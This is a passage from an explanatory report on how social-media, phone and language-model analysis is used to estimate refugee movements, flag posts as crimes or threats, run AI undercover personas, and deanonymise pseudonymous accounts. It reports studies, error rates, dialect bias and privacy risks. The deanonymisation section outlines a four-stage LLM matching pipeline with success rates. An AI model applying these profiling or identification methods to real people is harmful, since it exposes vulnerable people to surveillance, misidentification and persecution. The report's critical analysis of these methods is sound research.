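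Now suppose the survey also shows that 12 percent of younger residents would post, but only 4 percent of older ones. Of the 400 accounts, 240 belong to younger people and 160 to older people. That gives 240 ÷ 0.12 = 2,000 younger people and 160 ÷ 0.04 = 4,000 older people, for a total of 6,000. The first estimate was too low because most of the people who fled were older, and older people post less.

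The new total is very sensitive to the 4 percent figure. If only 2 percent of older residents would post, the same 160 accounts represent 8,000 people and the total rises to 10,000. The better correction can also require more profiling of individuals, because it depends on each account holder's age, which has to be inferred from their posts if the platform doesn't provide it.

To estimate the number of Ukrainian refugees in each country, Minora and colleagues used the simple version of the formula. They divided the number of Ukrainian-speaking Facebook users there by the share of the country's residents who use Facebook, which assumes that refugees use it as much as their hosts do. Counting by language left out Ukrainians who had set their accounts to Russian, the mother tongue of about 30 percent of Ukraine's population in the 2001 census. Facebook's figures also covered anyone active in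 the past 30 days, so a refugee who passed through Poland on the way to Germany could be counted in both countries.

Before the war, these Facebook estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with official figures for the number of Ukrainians living in each EU country. That is encouraging, but correlation only measures whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it would be just as high if every estimate were half the true number.

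Chi and colleagues, most of them employees of Facebook's owner, Meta, ran a much larger test. They estimated migration between 181 countries from the records of three billion users. They used signals such as profile locations and the internet addresses people connected from, without relying on what people wrote. For 2019, their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with New Zealand's official immigration figures and 0.94 with those of 22 European countries, and the totals were generally similar.

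Their work also shows that the simple formula, which divides by the national usage rate, overcounts migrants from poor countries. Wealthier people in those countries are more likely both to use Facebook and to emigrate, so migrants are more likely than their neighbours to be on Facebook. A weighting that took national income into account reduced the gap with Sweden's official figures by about 53 percent. But it badly underestimated the number of Samoans moving to New Zealand, who get their places by lottery, so wealth matters less than usual.

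The main version of this method is also slow, because it counts people as migrants only after they have lived in a new country for most of a year. An agency that needs early warning must use weaker signals. *Understanding the role of sentiment and emotion for predicting forced displacement* (2025) tested whether the tone of posts on X could give early warning of border crossings from Ukraine, and then looked at Sudan and Venezuela. Whether posts were positive or negative was a better indicator than specific emotions such as fear. Small language models trained for the task measured both better than word lists did. But the signals did not track crossings well at every time scale, which makes them less useful for predicting when people will leave.

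*Social media sentiment can predict when people move during crises*, an article by Stowe from the University of Notre Dame, describes a study of almost two million posts. Helge-Johannes Marahrens, one of the researchers, says the method works better in wars than in slow economic crises like Venezuela's. He also warns of false alarms and recommends treating the signal as a reason to investigate further.

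Official counts can also mislead. In September 2025, the Philippine government reported that 15.5 percent of the people of Aparri, a coastal municipality, were displaced. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) estimated 6.5 percent for the same day. Both figures may be right, because the government counted everyone who had left home, including those sheltering elsewhere in Aparri, whereas the phone method counted only people who had moved to another municipality.

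### How totals can harm people

An aid agency can plan a food delivery using totals, without names. But publishing only totals protects people less well when the group is small. If a table shows that three people moved from one village to one town in March, anyone who knows the village may know who they are.

Platforms can reduce this risk. Chi and colleagues added random noise to their figures. The noise changed 95 percent of the monthly estimates by fewer than seven people, which makes little difference to a flow of thousands but can hide a flow of three. In the Philippines, Meta withheld the count for any map square with fewer than ten users. Andrich, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data for Population Mapping*, found that this rule mostly hid thinly populated places. They filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which restored coverage for 5.5 percent of rural areas. Without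 such estimates, relief maps can leave out people in the remote villages that the rule is meant to protect.

Adding noise to the data and hiding counts protect individuals but not the group. If an anonymous map shows thousands of people heading for one border crossing, an aid agency can use it to decide where to send food, and a border force can use it to decide where to send guards.

A study of the Turkish border shows how detailed a map of group movements can be. In late February 2020, Türkiye announced that it would no longer stop refugees from leaving for Europe, and thousands of people travelled towards Greece and Bulgaria. *Combining Twitter and Mobile Phone Data to Observe Border-Rush* (Arcila Calderón, Aydoğdu and colleagues, 2025) uses a phone company's records to study this movement. One dataset gave daily totals for each phone mast within 20 km of the border. Another covered about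 38,000 foreign subscribers who had been in the border provinces, and was designed to show when phones dropped off the network, which could mean their owners had crossed. The researchers could also separate subscribers by nationality.

Researchers estimating group movements worked with anonymised totals and called for rules against oppressive surveillance. They found Twitter less useful for tracking movement, partly because only 1 to 3 percent of tweets carry a location. A language model that can infer locations from a tweet's text would weaken that limit and reduce the protection it gave people on the move.

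Governments have good reasons to want this information. They have to house and register the people who arrive, and they may need to rescue some of them on the way. But they can also use the same map for other purposes. The EU's asylum agency monitored migrants' posts until the EU's data protection supervisor ordered it to stop.

### Why a few points identify most people

Someone also has to hold the individual records behind the totals. Removing names from those records protects people less than one might expect, because very few people follow the same path through a day. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts that Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to distinguish the vast majority of people in a set of phone records. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* puts the figure at 95 percent.

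The share of people who can be singled out from a few location points varies with the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 percent of frequent callers in Shenzhen, in southern China, and that adding more points never raised the share much above 80 percent. People can also be singled out in very large datasets. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found a lower bound of 22 percent, using records accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data treats 5 percent as the highest acceptable risk.

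Even when a path is unique in a set of records, identifying the person who took it requires outside information about where a known person was. Posts can supply that information, as they did for the invented writer near Clark Park. An agency that removes account names but keeps each post's origin, destination and time may therefore still hold records that someone else can trace to a person.

### The Uyghur inflow proposal

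A proposal from China shows how a system for estimating movements could be designed from the start to control a group. OpenAI's misuse report *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked for help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model." The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in China's far west.

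The tool would analyse transport bookings and compare them with police records to give early warning when people classed as both "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were travelling. According to OpenAI, the proposal did not define that category any further. If the category is loose enough, it could include people only because they are Uyghur or know Uyghurs.

OpenAI banned the user, who had asked ChatGPT for help with a general proposal but never asked it to build the tool. The company could not confirm what technology the user meant to use or whether any government body had used such a system. The case is evidence that someone wanted this tool and thought it worth proposing, but not that it exists or would work.

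OpenAI also does not mention social media posts in its description. A state that can see transport bookings has less need to infer people's journeys from their posts. The only known use of the language model in the project was to help with the paperwork.

A relief map and the proposed warning model both measure the arrival of a group, but the model would have to identify the group's members before it could count them. A relief planner can work from a count without ever learning who is in it. Comparing bookings with police records, however, would presumably mean checking travellers one by one. Meta withholds a count when fewer than ten people are in a map square, whereas the warning model could raise an alarm over a single traveller.

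## Flagging posts as signs of crime or threat

A mistaken flag can send police to the wrong person's home, whereas mistakes in a count of people can cancel out. How often flags are right depends on the model, what it is used to detect, and how rare that is.

### How a model flags a post

Flagging posts starts with a written definition of what to look for. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) contains one for threats of political violence, with a clarification and examples. In a typical case, a militant group's spokesman threatens attacks unless a policy changes. A report that a man killed his cousin doesn't count, because it describes violence that has already happened. A broad definition can cover ordinary criticism, as when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) counts "negative references" to itself.

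The model then gives each post a label or a score. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to score politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. Threats scored 3, but so did hate speech and dehumanising language, so isolating the threats would have required a separate label. Tweets that reported someone else's threat without endorsing it usually scored 0.

Next, someone sets a threshold, the score at which a post goes to a human reviewer. Suppose a model rates posts from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to be threats, and it gives 60 to a football fan's post that reads, "If they play that song again I'm burning this stadium down." A reviewer will see the post if the threshold is 50 but not if it is 80. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also flags more harmless posts like the fan's.

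Finally, a person reads the flagged post and decides whether to drop it, look further into the account or pass it on.

### Offers, threats and predictions

Crime detection on social media includes finding illegal offers, detecting threats and predicting who will offend. These tasks need different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

Open offers of drugs or stolen cards are the easiest signs of crime to find. The seller has to make the offer clear enough for strangers to recognise, so a model can usually recognise it too. A reviewer can then check whether the account has made similar offers.

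Wording alone is often not enough to show whether a threat is real, because the same sentence can be a plan, a joke, a quotation or a line from a video game, depending on who wrote it and to whom. A model's label does not determine whether a post meets the test US courts use to decide which threats the law may punish.

A post can't confirm a prediction that someone will offend, because the crime hasn't happened. According to EFF, the data-mining company Palantir provided New Orleans police with software that combined social media history with other data to estimate who was likely to commit violence or become a victim of it. Such a system is hard to test. Police records show only whom the police caught, so a model trained on them may partly learn where officers were already looking. Weak evidence can also be mistaken for a pattern. EFF reports that police and prosecutors have used Facebook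 likes, photographs and associations to falsely claim that people belonged to gangs. EU law bans some kinds of crime prediction.

The experiments below tested models on drug references, illegal offers and threats. None tested whether a model can pick out future offenders, so a good result is not evidence that it can.

### Drug slang

In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford tested four models on tweets that might refer to opioids. Word lists are unreliable for drug slang because much of it also has innocent meanings. "Smack" can mean heroin or a slap, and "fenty" can mean fentanyl or a brand of make-up.

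The researchers took every tweet containing "smack" from a random 1 percent of Twitter posts in September 2022. One of them read all 5,895 and judged that 28 were about opioids. The models produced these results:

| Model | Tweets flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 25 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 32 | 23 | 72% | 82% |
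| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 27 | 38% | 96% |

A word list that included "smack" would have flagged all 5,895 tweets, with a precision of about 0.5 percent. Even Gemini was far more precise. Its 45 mistakes are also less serious than they look, because the human reader had marked 25 of those tweets "unsure."

Carpenter and colleagues then tried the models on tweets they had not filtered by keyword, from users in New York and California. The models found 69 to 97 percent of the opioid tweets, while the best of six word lists found 39 percent. Four of the lists had higher precision than any of the models, because those lists mostly contained words with no other meaning. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) found the same pattern of high precision and low recall in word-based tools for detecting drug jargon. The models' measured recall in the Stanford test is probably too high, because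 the researchers read every tweet GPT-4 had flagged but only a small sample of the rest. They will therefore have missed many opioid tweets that GPT-4 had not flagged.

New slang makes detection harder but does not prevent it. When researchers replaced drug terms with the names of Pokémon characters, language models still detected 59 percent of the opioid tweets on average, and 98 percent of their flags were correct.

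GPT-4's provider also blocked the model from processing 267 of the "smack" tweets. Most blocked tweets were graphically violent or sexual, and none of these 267 was clearly about opioids, so blocking them had little effect on the search for drug posts. A threat detector built on the same service could miss the posts it is meant to find.

All of this measures only whether a tweet mentions opioids, which does not show that the writer sells or uses them. One correctly flagged tweet was about the need to get illicit fentanyl off the streets. Counting such tweets can help a health department follow an epidemic, a use Carpenter and colleagues support. They strongly oppose using the method to profile or prosecute individuals, and argue that no analysis of someone's posts can reliably show whether that person takes opioids, because what people write online may be untrue.

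### Illegal offers and trafficking adverts

Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), in *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, came closer to testing actual offers. They trained two small language models on about 3,300 pages from the dark web, the part of the internet people reach through anonymising software. On 418 other pages, the better model, Llama 3.2, separated illicit from legal content with 89 percent accuracy. A much older method based on word counts, which needs less computing power, reached 90 percent.

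The language model was more useful for sorting pages into 40 categories, such as illegal drugs or counterfeit credit cards. It scored 0.61 out of 1, against 0.44 for the older method, on a measure that combines precision and recall and weights all categories equally. A language model may therefore add little for an agency that only wants to find suspicious pages, but it could help a lot if the agency has to send each page to the right team. Both methods could do worse on social media, because dark-web sellers write more openly than people on Instagram or X.

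Trafficking adverts are harder to flag because the text often doesn't reveal the crime. An advert for sexual services may come from someone working by choice, a trafficker controlling a victim, or a scammer. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) lists clues that investigators use to tell them apart, including certain wording, unusual prices and inconsistencies between adverts. The thesis gives two reasons for automation: there are far more adverts than police can read, and sellers on dark-web markets move from site to site to avoid detection.

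Police already use software on a large scale to flag online posts as signs of crime. According to *Improving Reliability of Human Trafficking Alerts in Airports* (2025), more than 200 law enforcement agencies use Memex, a platform that indexes more than 100 million adverts. Risk scores help investigators choose which adverts to look at first. Researchers who have collected and linked sex adverts since 2019 report in *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) that their work has helped identify more than 60 potential victims. This is a real benefit, but the figure doesn't show what share of the leads were right. The researchers say that distinguishing adverts featuring victims from voluntary ones and scams is a significant challenge.

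### Violent threats

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, trained several models on 915 threatening texts and up to 10,000 harmless ones. In one of the two hardest tests, Llama-2, an open-weight model from 2023, found 82 of 95 threats and wrongly flagged 6 of almost 1,000 harmless texts, for a precision of 93 percent and a recall of 86 percent. These counts are worked out from the combined scores in the paper.

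BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model, found only 14 of the 95 threats. Its accuracy was still 92 percent, because most of the texts were harmless. A police department that saw only the accuracy figure might buy a system that misses six threats out of seven.

Llama-2's result is impressive for a model that is now old, and newer ones may well do better. But a third of the threats came from a different collection than the harmless texts, so the model may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart. The labels are also uncertain because, as *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes, people frequently disagree about what counts as violent content. The most important difference from real use is that threats made up about 8 percent of the texts in this test but are far rarer on social media.

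### When real threats are rare

Suppose an agency checks 10 million posts, of which 100 are real threats, and its model finds 95 of them. The number of false flags depends on the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the model wrongly flags:

| False positive rate | False flags | Real threats flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
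| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts, the agency gets about a thousand false flags for every real threat. Even if it wrongly flags only one harmless post in 10,000, fewer than one flag in ten is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 100,000.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues' test imply a false positive rate of about 0.6 percent for Llama-2. If the model performed the same way on the agency's posts, it would flag 86 of the 100 threats and about 60,000 harmless posts, so its precision would fall from 93 percent to about 0.14 percent. Its actual precision would probably be higher, because the harmless texts in the test came from a hate-speech collection, and posts about lunch or the weather are easier to dismiss.

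The same effect appears in Carpenter and colleagues' results. About 7 percent of the "fenty" tweets were about opioids, and 86 percent of Gemini's flags on them were correct. Only 0.5 percent of the "smack" tweets were about opioids, and 38 percent of the flags were correct. Gemini flagged a smaller share of the irrelevant tweets in the "smack" test, but there were so many more of them for each relevant tweet that its precision fell by more than half.

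False flags also add up for each person. Someone who writes 1,000 posts a year can expect ten false flags if 1 percent of posts are wrongly flagged. If the rate is 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is about one in ten, assuming mistakes occur at random.

An agency can improve these odds by checking fewer posts, such as only those that the public reports as threatening. If people report 10,000 posts and 50 are real threats, the model with a 1 percent false positive rate would flag about 48 real threats and 100 harmless posts, so about a third of its flags would be right. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of broad monitoring, accepts this kind of use. It says a specific and credible threat reported to the FBI can be enough by itself to justify opening an investigation.

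### Flags as leads for human review

Defenders of flagging reply that nobody is arrested because of a score, since a person checks each flag before anything happens. This is a good reply when the list of flagged posts is short. At a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, the agency has about 1,100 posts to read out of 10 million, and 95 of them are real threats. Reading them at a minute each takes about 18 hours, which few people responsible for preventing a school shooting would refuse to spend.

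At 1 percent, the same work takes almost 1,700 hours, most of a year for one full-time reviewer. The reviewer's own mistakes also matter more. If reviewers keep every real threat and correctly dismiss 99 percent of the false flags, about 1,000 harmless posts remain alongside the 95 threats, so most of the people the police then investigate have made no threat.

Reviewers would have to be very consistent to do even that well. Two of the Stanford researchers independently labelled 2,000 tweets by whether they were about opioids, and their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That judgment is probably easier than deciding whether a stranger means a threat.

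Reviewers may also defer to the software because of automation bias or fear of blame, but deferring isn't always a mistake. In the Stanford study, all four models flagged a tweet containing the word "actavis," which the human reader had marked as irrelevant. The researchers later realised that Actavis used to make a codeine cough syrup, and that the models were probably right. Reviewers add something only if they sometimes overrule the software, though doing so every time would lose some of its value.

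None of these experiments had police officers review the flags, so they can't show how often an officer would catch a model's mistake. An agency could find out by slipping known harmless posts into the queue and counting how many its reviewers forward.

People who choose posts themselves can also collect too much. Homeland Security lawyers reviewed agents' searches in 2021, and the agents had gathered "memes, hyperbole" and constitutionally protected political speech, according to the Brennan Center. A model with a narrow definition to work from could have done better, but one with a broad definition could have collected the same sort of material much faster.

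### Dialect

The calculation of false flags per person assumed that errors are random. If a model tends to misread a particular group's writing, it will repeatedly flag the same people, and reviewers who misread that writing in the same way may not notice.

The best evidence concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. They measured how strongly the models associated each version with various adjectives. Since only the dialect changed, any difference had to come from the dialect.

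*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) summarizes a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which most of the language models attached more negative adjectives to African American English texts than people had attached to African Americans in any survey since the 1930s. The models described African Americans much more positively when the researchers named the race. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more polite and helpful, had removed the open prejudice but left the hidden kind. The models were also more likely to convict a hypothetical defendant who spoke African American English.

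Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 more recent models, including GPT-5, on a task much closer to flagging. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short messages that had the same content in both dialects. All 19 were more likely to call a message angry when it was in African American English, by an average of 15 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant in only nine. Eighteen were more likely to call such messages toxic, by an average of 9 points.

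So the earlier result also holds for models released up to 2025, and changing supplier probably won't solve the problem. The size of the effect is less certain. Törnberg used only 20 pairs of messages for these two questions, and wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may contain more dialect features than real posts of the same length. The test also didn't cover threats. But an agency that used anger or toxicity to decide which posts to examine more closely would send more posts by Black users to its reviewers.

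Törnberg also changed the names in otherwise identical texts, and names associated with Black people raised ratings of aggressiveness by only about 1 percentage point. An agency that tested its system just by swapping names might therefore miss this problem and conclude that the system was nearly fair.

The bias extends beyond the United States. Abdullah and Orji tested how ten open-weight models judge people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin generally fared worst. A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, but two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

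One possible cause is a lack of training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. This is unlikely to be the only cause, because the models in Abdullah and Orji's study rated standard Nigerian English above standard American English when judging tenants. What people have written about a dialect's speakers presumably matters too.

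It is still unclear how far these associations change real decisions. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) says that researchers still need to study how they affect a full decision process, including the people in it. A clear definition of a threat might reduce the effect by giving the model less room to judge tone. An agency could check this by running matched pairs of threats and harmless posts through its own system.

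### Lyrics, sarcasm and other languages

Evidence on other kinds of misreading is more limited. In one example from Carpenter and colleagues, a tweet used the phrase "drank in my cup," from a song about a codeine drink. GPT-4 and Gemini flagged it as opioid-related, and GPT-5 and Claude did not. A researcher counting drug references could defend either answer, but a police officer looking for drug users would be wrong to follow up a song lyric. EFF warns that officers, too, misread lyrics and inside jokes.

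A model that is good at recognising sarcasm can still miss it in a single post, which may not contain enough information for anyone to be sure. Similarly, a reclaimed slur, which members of a group use among themselves, can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another, and a system given only the post, without the account or the conversation, often cannot distinguish the two. More context would help, but providing it means collecting more data about the writer and the people they talk to.

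Translation errors can be worse, because a reviewer who doesn't know the original language can't easily catch them. Just Security describes Instagram users whose Arabic profiles contained the word "Palestinian," a Palestinian flag and the phrase "praise be to God." The English translation added the word "terrorist," so to anyone screening the profiles in English, the users would have appeared to be calling themselves terrorists.

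Languages with little training data also lack the labelled examples of threats needed to measure a model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues had trouble finding enough threatening texts even in English, and say the shortage is greater in such languages. An agency may therefore be using a model in one of these languages without anyone knowing how often it is wrong.

### AI personas that talk to suspects

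Some police software starts conversations as well as reading posts. Massive Blue, a company in New York, sells Overwatch, which runs AI-generated characters that talk to people by text message and on social media. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* used public records to show that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists.

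The case for using software to play undercover characters online is that undercover work is slow and an officer can keep up only a limited number of conversations. Traffickers and people who exploit children look for victims on social media, so a convincing character could make contact with them before they find a real victim.

There is little evidence that Overwatch achieves this. 404 Media reported that it had not led to any known arrests as of summer 2024. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* reports that the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, had made no arrests after six months and nearly half a million dollars in spending, although the department was following a lead in an arson case. Investigations can take longer than six months, so this doesn't prove that the product fails. The market has grown anyway. KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) describes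 a company offering AI personas to police departments across the United States.

Police have had documented results with a more limited use of AI, in which an officer conducts the conversation. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes a case in which an officer put an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy on a dating app. When a man contacted the profile, the officer replied as the boy and gave his age as 15. Police identified the man through his phone number and facial recognition, and arrested him when he arrived to meet the boy. In another case, investigators used AI-generated images of children to catch a man distributing child abuse material, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. The method predates current AI; in 2013, a Dutch children's charity used a computer-generated girl called Sweetie to talk to men online.

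These cases are weak evidence for Overwatch. The AI supplied a picture, but an officer decided what to write and could later explain those decisions in court. The man on the dating app also made the first approach and then committed to a meeting, which gave police far more evidence than a flagged post would. A character that seeks out protesters starts with people who may have no connection to any crime, so the base rate is low again. It also influences what they write, so an angry reply may partly be a reaction to what the software wrote first.

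A defendant would need the full conversation to argue that point. Criminal Legal News asks whether detectives could leave some exchanges out of the record, or fail to mention that an AI produced the lead. The public has also had trouble finding out how police use the product. In *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, Koebler requested the county's instructions and presentations on Overwatch under Arizona's public records law, and the request is listed as rejected.

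## Identifying the person behind an account

Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or an anonymous text to a real person, or to that person's other accounts. Inferring someone's city or job reduces the number of candidates, but an investigator still has to find the one person who fits all the clues. Until recently, that took either structured data or slow manual work.

### Matching records before language models

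A few ordinary facts are enough to single out most people. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and sex together were unique for 87 percent of the US population, as Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. People under 80 have more than 58,000 possible combinations of sex and birth date, and most zip codes have far fewer residents than that.

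Records without names can still identify people if a second list contains the same facts alongside names. Netflix once published customers' film ratings under anonymous numbers for a competition to improve its recommendations. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could link such records to public profiles on the film site IMDb using a handful of ratings.

Their method gave more weight to rare films, because two people who have both rated an obscure documentary are more likely to be the same person than two who have both rated *Titanic*. Lermen and colleagues used a version of this score for comparison with language models:

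**similarity = total weight of the attributes two records share ÷ total weight of all attributes in either record**

The weight of an attribute is 1 ÷ log(1 + the number of people who have it). An attribute that 10 people have gets a weight of about 0.42, and one that 100,000 people have gets about 0.09, so the rare one counts almost five times as much.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack on samples of 1,000 users, after adding errors to the ratings and dates. The old method found the right record about 98 percent of the time when the attacker knew eight of a person's ratings, and 56 to 60 percent of the time when the attacker knew only two. GPT-5, with plain instructions and no special formula, scored 99 percent with eight ratings and 79 percent with two. Claude 4.5 scored 53 percent with two, and its results varied a lot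 from sample to sample. Language models spare the attacker the work of designing a method for this task, but they are not always more accurate.

The old method also needs both records in the same form. It can compare two lists of ratings, but not a CV with 500 comments on various topics. Lermen and colleagues tried to make this comparison possible by reducing CVs and forum comments to 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, but the old method then ranked the right account first only 5.1 percent of the time.

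Search histories are a little closer to social media posts, because they contain free text. Ko and colleagues took 40 histories from a large set that AOL released without names in 2006 and gave them to an agent, a model that can search the web and plan its own steps. It named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public records. Each identification linked a name to the person's whole search history, including any searches about an illness, a debt or a family crisis. The researchers had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so one in four is not a typical success rate.

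### The four stages of a match

Lermen and colleagues divide deanonymisation into four stages: extracting clues, searching for candidates, reasoning about the best ones and calibrating confidence. An analyst with a large collection of professional profiles might follow these stages to try to find the one belonging to the invented writer near Clark Park in Philadelphia.

A model first reads the posts, discards those that reveal nothing about the writer and summarises the rest. The summary might describe someone who lives in west Philadelphia, takes the trolley to work, complains about night shifts, and has a nursing degree from Pittsburgh and a cousin in Baltimore. The model also summarises each professional profile.

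Comparing the writer with every profile one at a time would take a lot of computation, so software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It can then find the nearest profiles quickly, even among millions. "Works nights as a nurse" and "RN, overnight intensive care" have few words in common, but their embeddings will be similar.

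Embeddings are good for making a shortlist but not for choosing from it. In one test on Reddit users, the right profile came first about 60 percent of the time and was in the top 15 about 80 percent. So a model reads the shortlisted profiles and picks the most likely one, and in some of the tests it could also reject them all. It might find, for example, that a nurse who otherwise matches moved to Denver a year before the trolley posts began.

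In the last stage, the analyst decides which matches to trust. The model can give each proposed match a confidence score, or it can compare the matches two at a time and rank them. The analyst then sets a threshold, as with flagged posts, and discards the matches below it. Lermen and colleagues report recall at a chosen level of precision and calculate recall only among people who have a true match.

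### Results on Hacker News and Reddit

In the simplest test, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent with web access descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The descriptions were based on the users' posts but left out names and links. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. It cost between $1 and $4 per user to run.

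The agent did worse on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with a precision of 72 percent, and 9 of 36 people who had discussed careers in software, with a precision of 90 percent. The researchers think the second group was harder to identify because many of their comments were about generic topics and did not mention employers or projects.

They tested the four stages on larger groups:

| Task | Candidates | Old method, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 90% precision |
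|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts across film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer posts | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

In the LinkedIn test, most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage. Searching by embedding alone had a recall of only 4.4 percent at 99 percent precision. At 90 percent precision, recall fell only from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45 percent with a million candidates, though nobody has tested that.

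The film task was much harder because the system could use only what people had written about films, and almost half of the users had just one film in common between their two sets of posts. At 90 percent precision, the system found 3 percent of the users with one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more. A person who posts more is therefore much easier to match, even if they write only about a harmless subject such as horror films.

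Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify people from real redacted interviews, in which 125 scientists described how they use AI. Anthropic had removed names and some other details before releasing the interviews. The agent searched for 33 of the scientists and named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct, though they had no official list to check against. Ko and colleagues identified six scientists from the same interviews, as did an earlier study by Tianshi Li, but the three groups may not have found the same people.

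Scientists are unusually easy to find this way because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names, which few nurses or bus drivers do. In one of Ko and colleagues' cases, the interviewee described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as on a public profile.

### How the researchers knew the right answers

To score these tests, researchers need to know who owns each account, which they usually can't find out for a truly pseudonymous one. For the Hacker News tests, Lermen and colleagues chose people whose forum profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model then removed names, links and usernames but left employers' names, universities, interests and the names of colleagues. For the larger Reddit tests, the researchers split each person's posts into two sets and treated them as separate accounts. In one of these tests, they left a one-year gap between the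 two sets.

Both approaches probably overstate recall. People who link to their own CV are not hiding, so they may talk freely about their employer. Two halves of one Reddit account will resemble each other more than a person's main account resembles a secret one. Someone who opens a second account to write about an abusive marriage may never mention films or work there. Lermen and colleagues accept this and say the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

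They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for real accounts, because there is no reason for a well-calibrated system to be wrong more often about an average user. This is plausible for people who reveal little, since the system should give no answer for them. It is less certain for someone whose details closely match many other people's, such as one of several hundred night-shift nurses in the same city.

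The models may also have been trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts, so their results may partly reflect memorized identities. Giving them more time to reason improved the results, which suggests that memorization is not the whole explanation. A real attacker would benefit from memorization too.

### When most accounts have no match

In the tests in the table, every person had a match among the candidates. In practice, the account's owner may not be in the analyst's collection, in which case any name the system produces is wrong.

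Suppose a system has 68 percent recall and 90 percent precision when everyone has a match. Given 1,000 accounts, it correctly identifies 680 people and names the wrong person for about 76, or 7.6 percent of the accounts. Now suppose only one account in ten has a match, and the system still names a wrong person 7.6 percent of the time:

| | Accounts | Correct names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
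| Owner is in the collection | 100 | 68 | about 8 |
| Owner is not in the collection | 900 | 0 | about 68 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | about 76 |

Precision falls from 90 percent to about 47 percent, so more than half of the names are wrong. If only one account in a hundred has a match, precision falls to about 8 percent.

This example assumes that a missing owner doesn't change how often the system names a wrong person. Lermen and colleagues' own formula allows the two error rates to differ:

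**precision = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)**

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, T is recall, and F and N are the rates of wrong names for accounts with and without a match. With π = 0.1, T = 0.68, and F and N both 0.076, the formula also gives 47 percent. The true figure could be higher if the system detects when no candidate fits well.

An analyst can also respond to a low share of matches by raising the threshold, which restores precision but lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues calculated this loss of recall for the split Reddit accounts, using the system without its final ranking step. With precision held at 90 percent, recall levelled off at about 9 percent, even when only one account in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that such a system could still pick out a few identifiable people in a crowd of unidentifiable ones.

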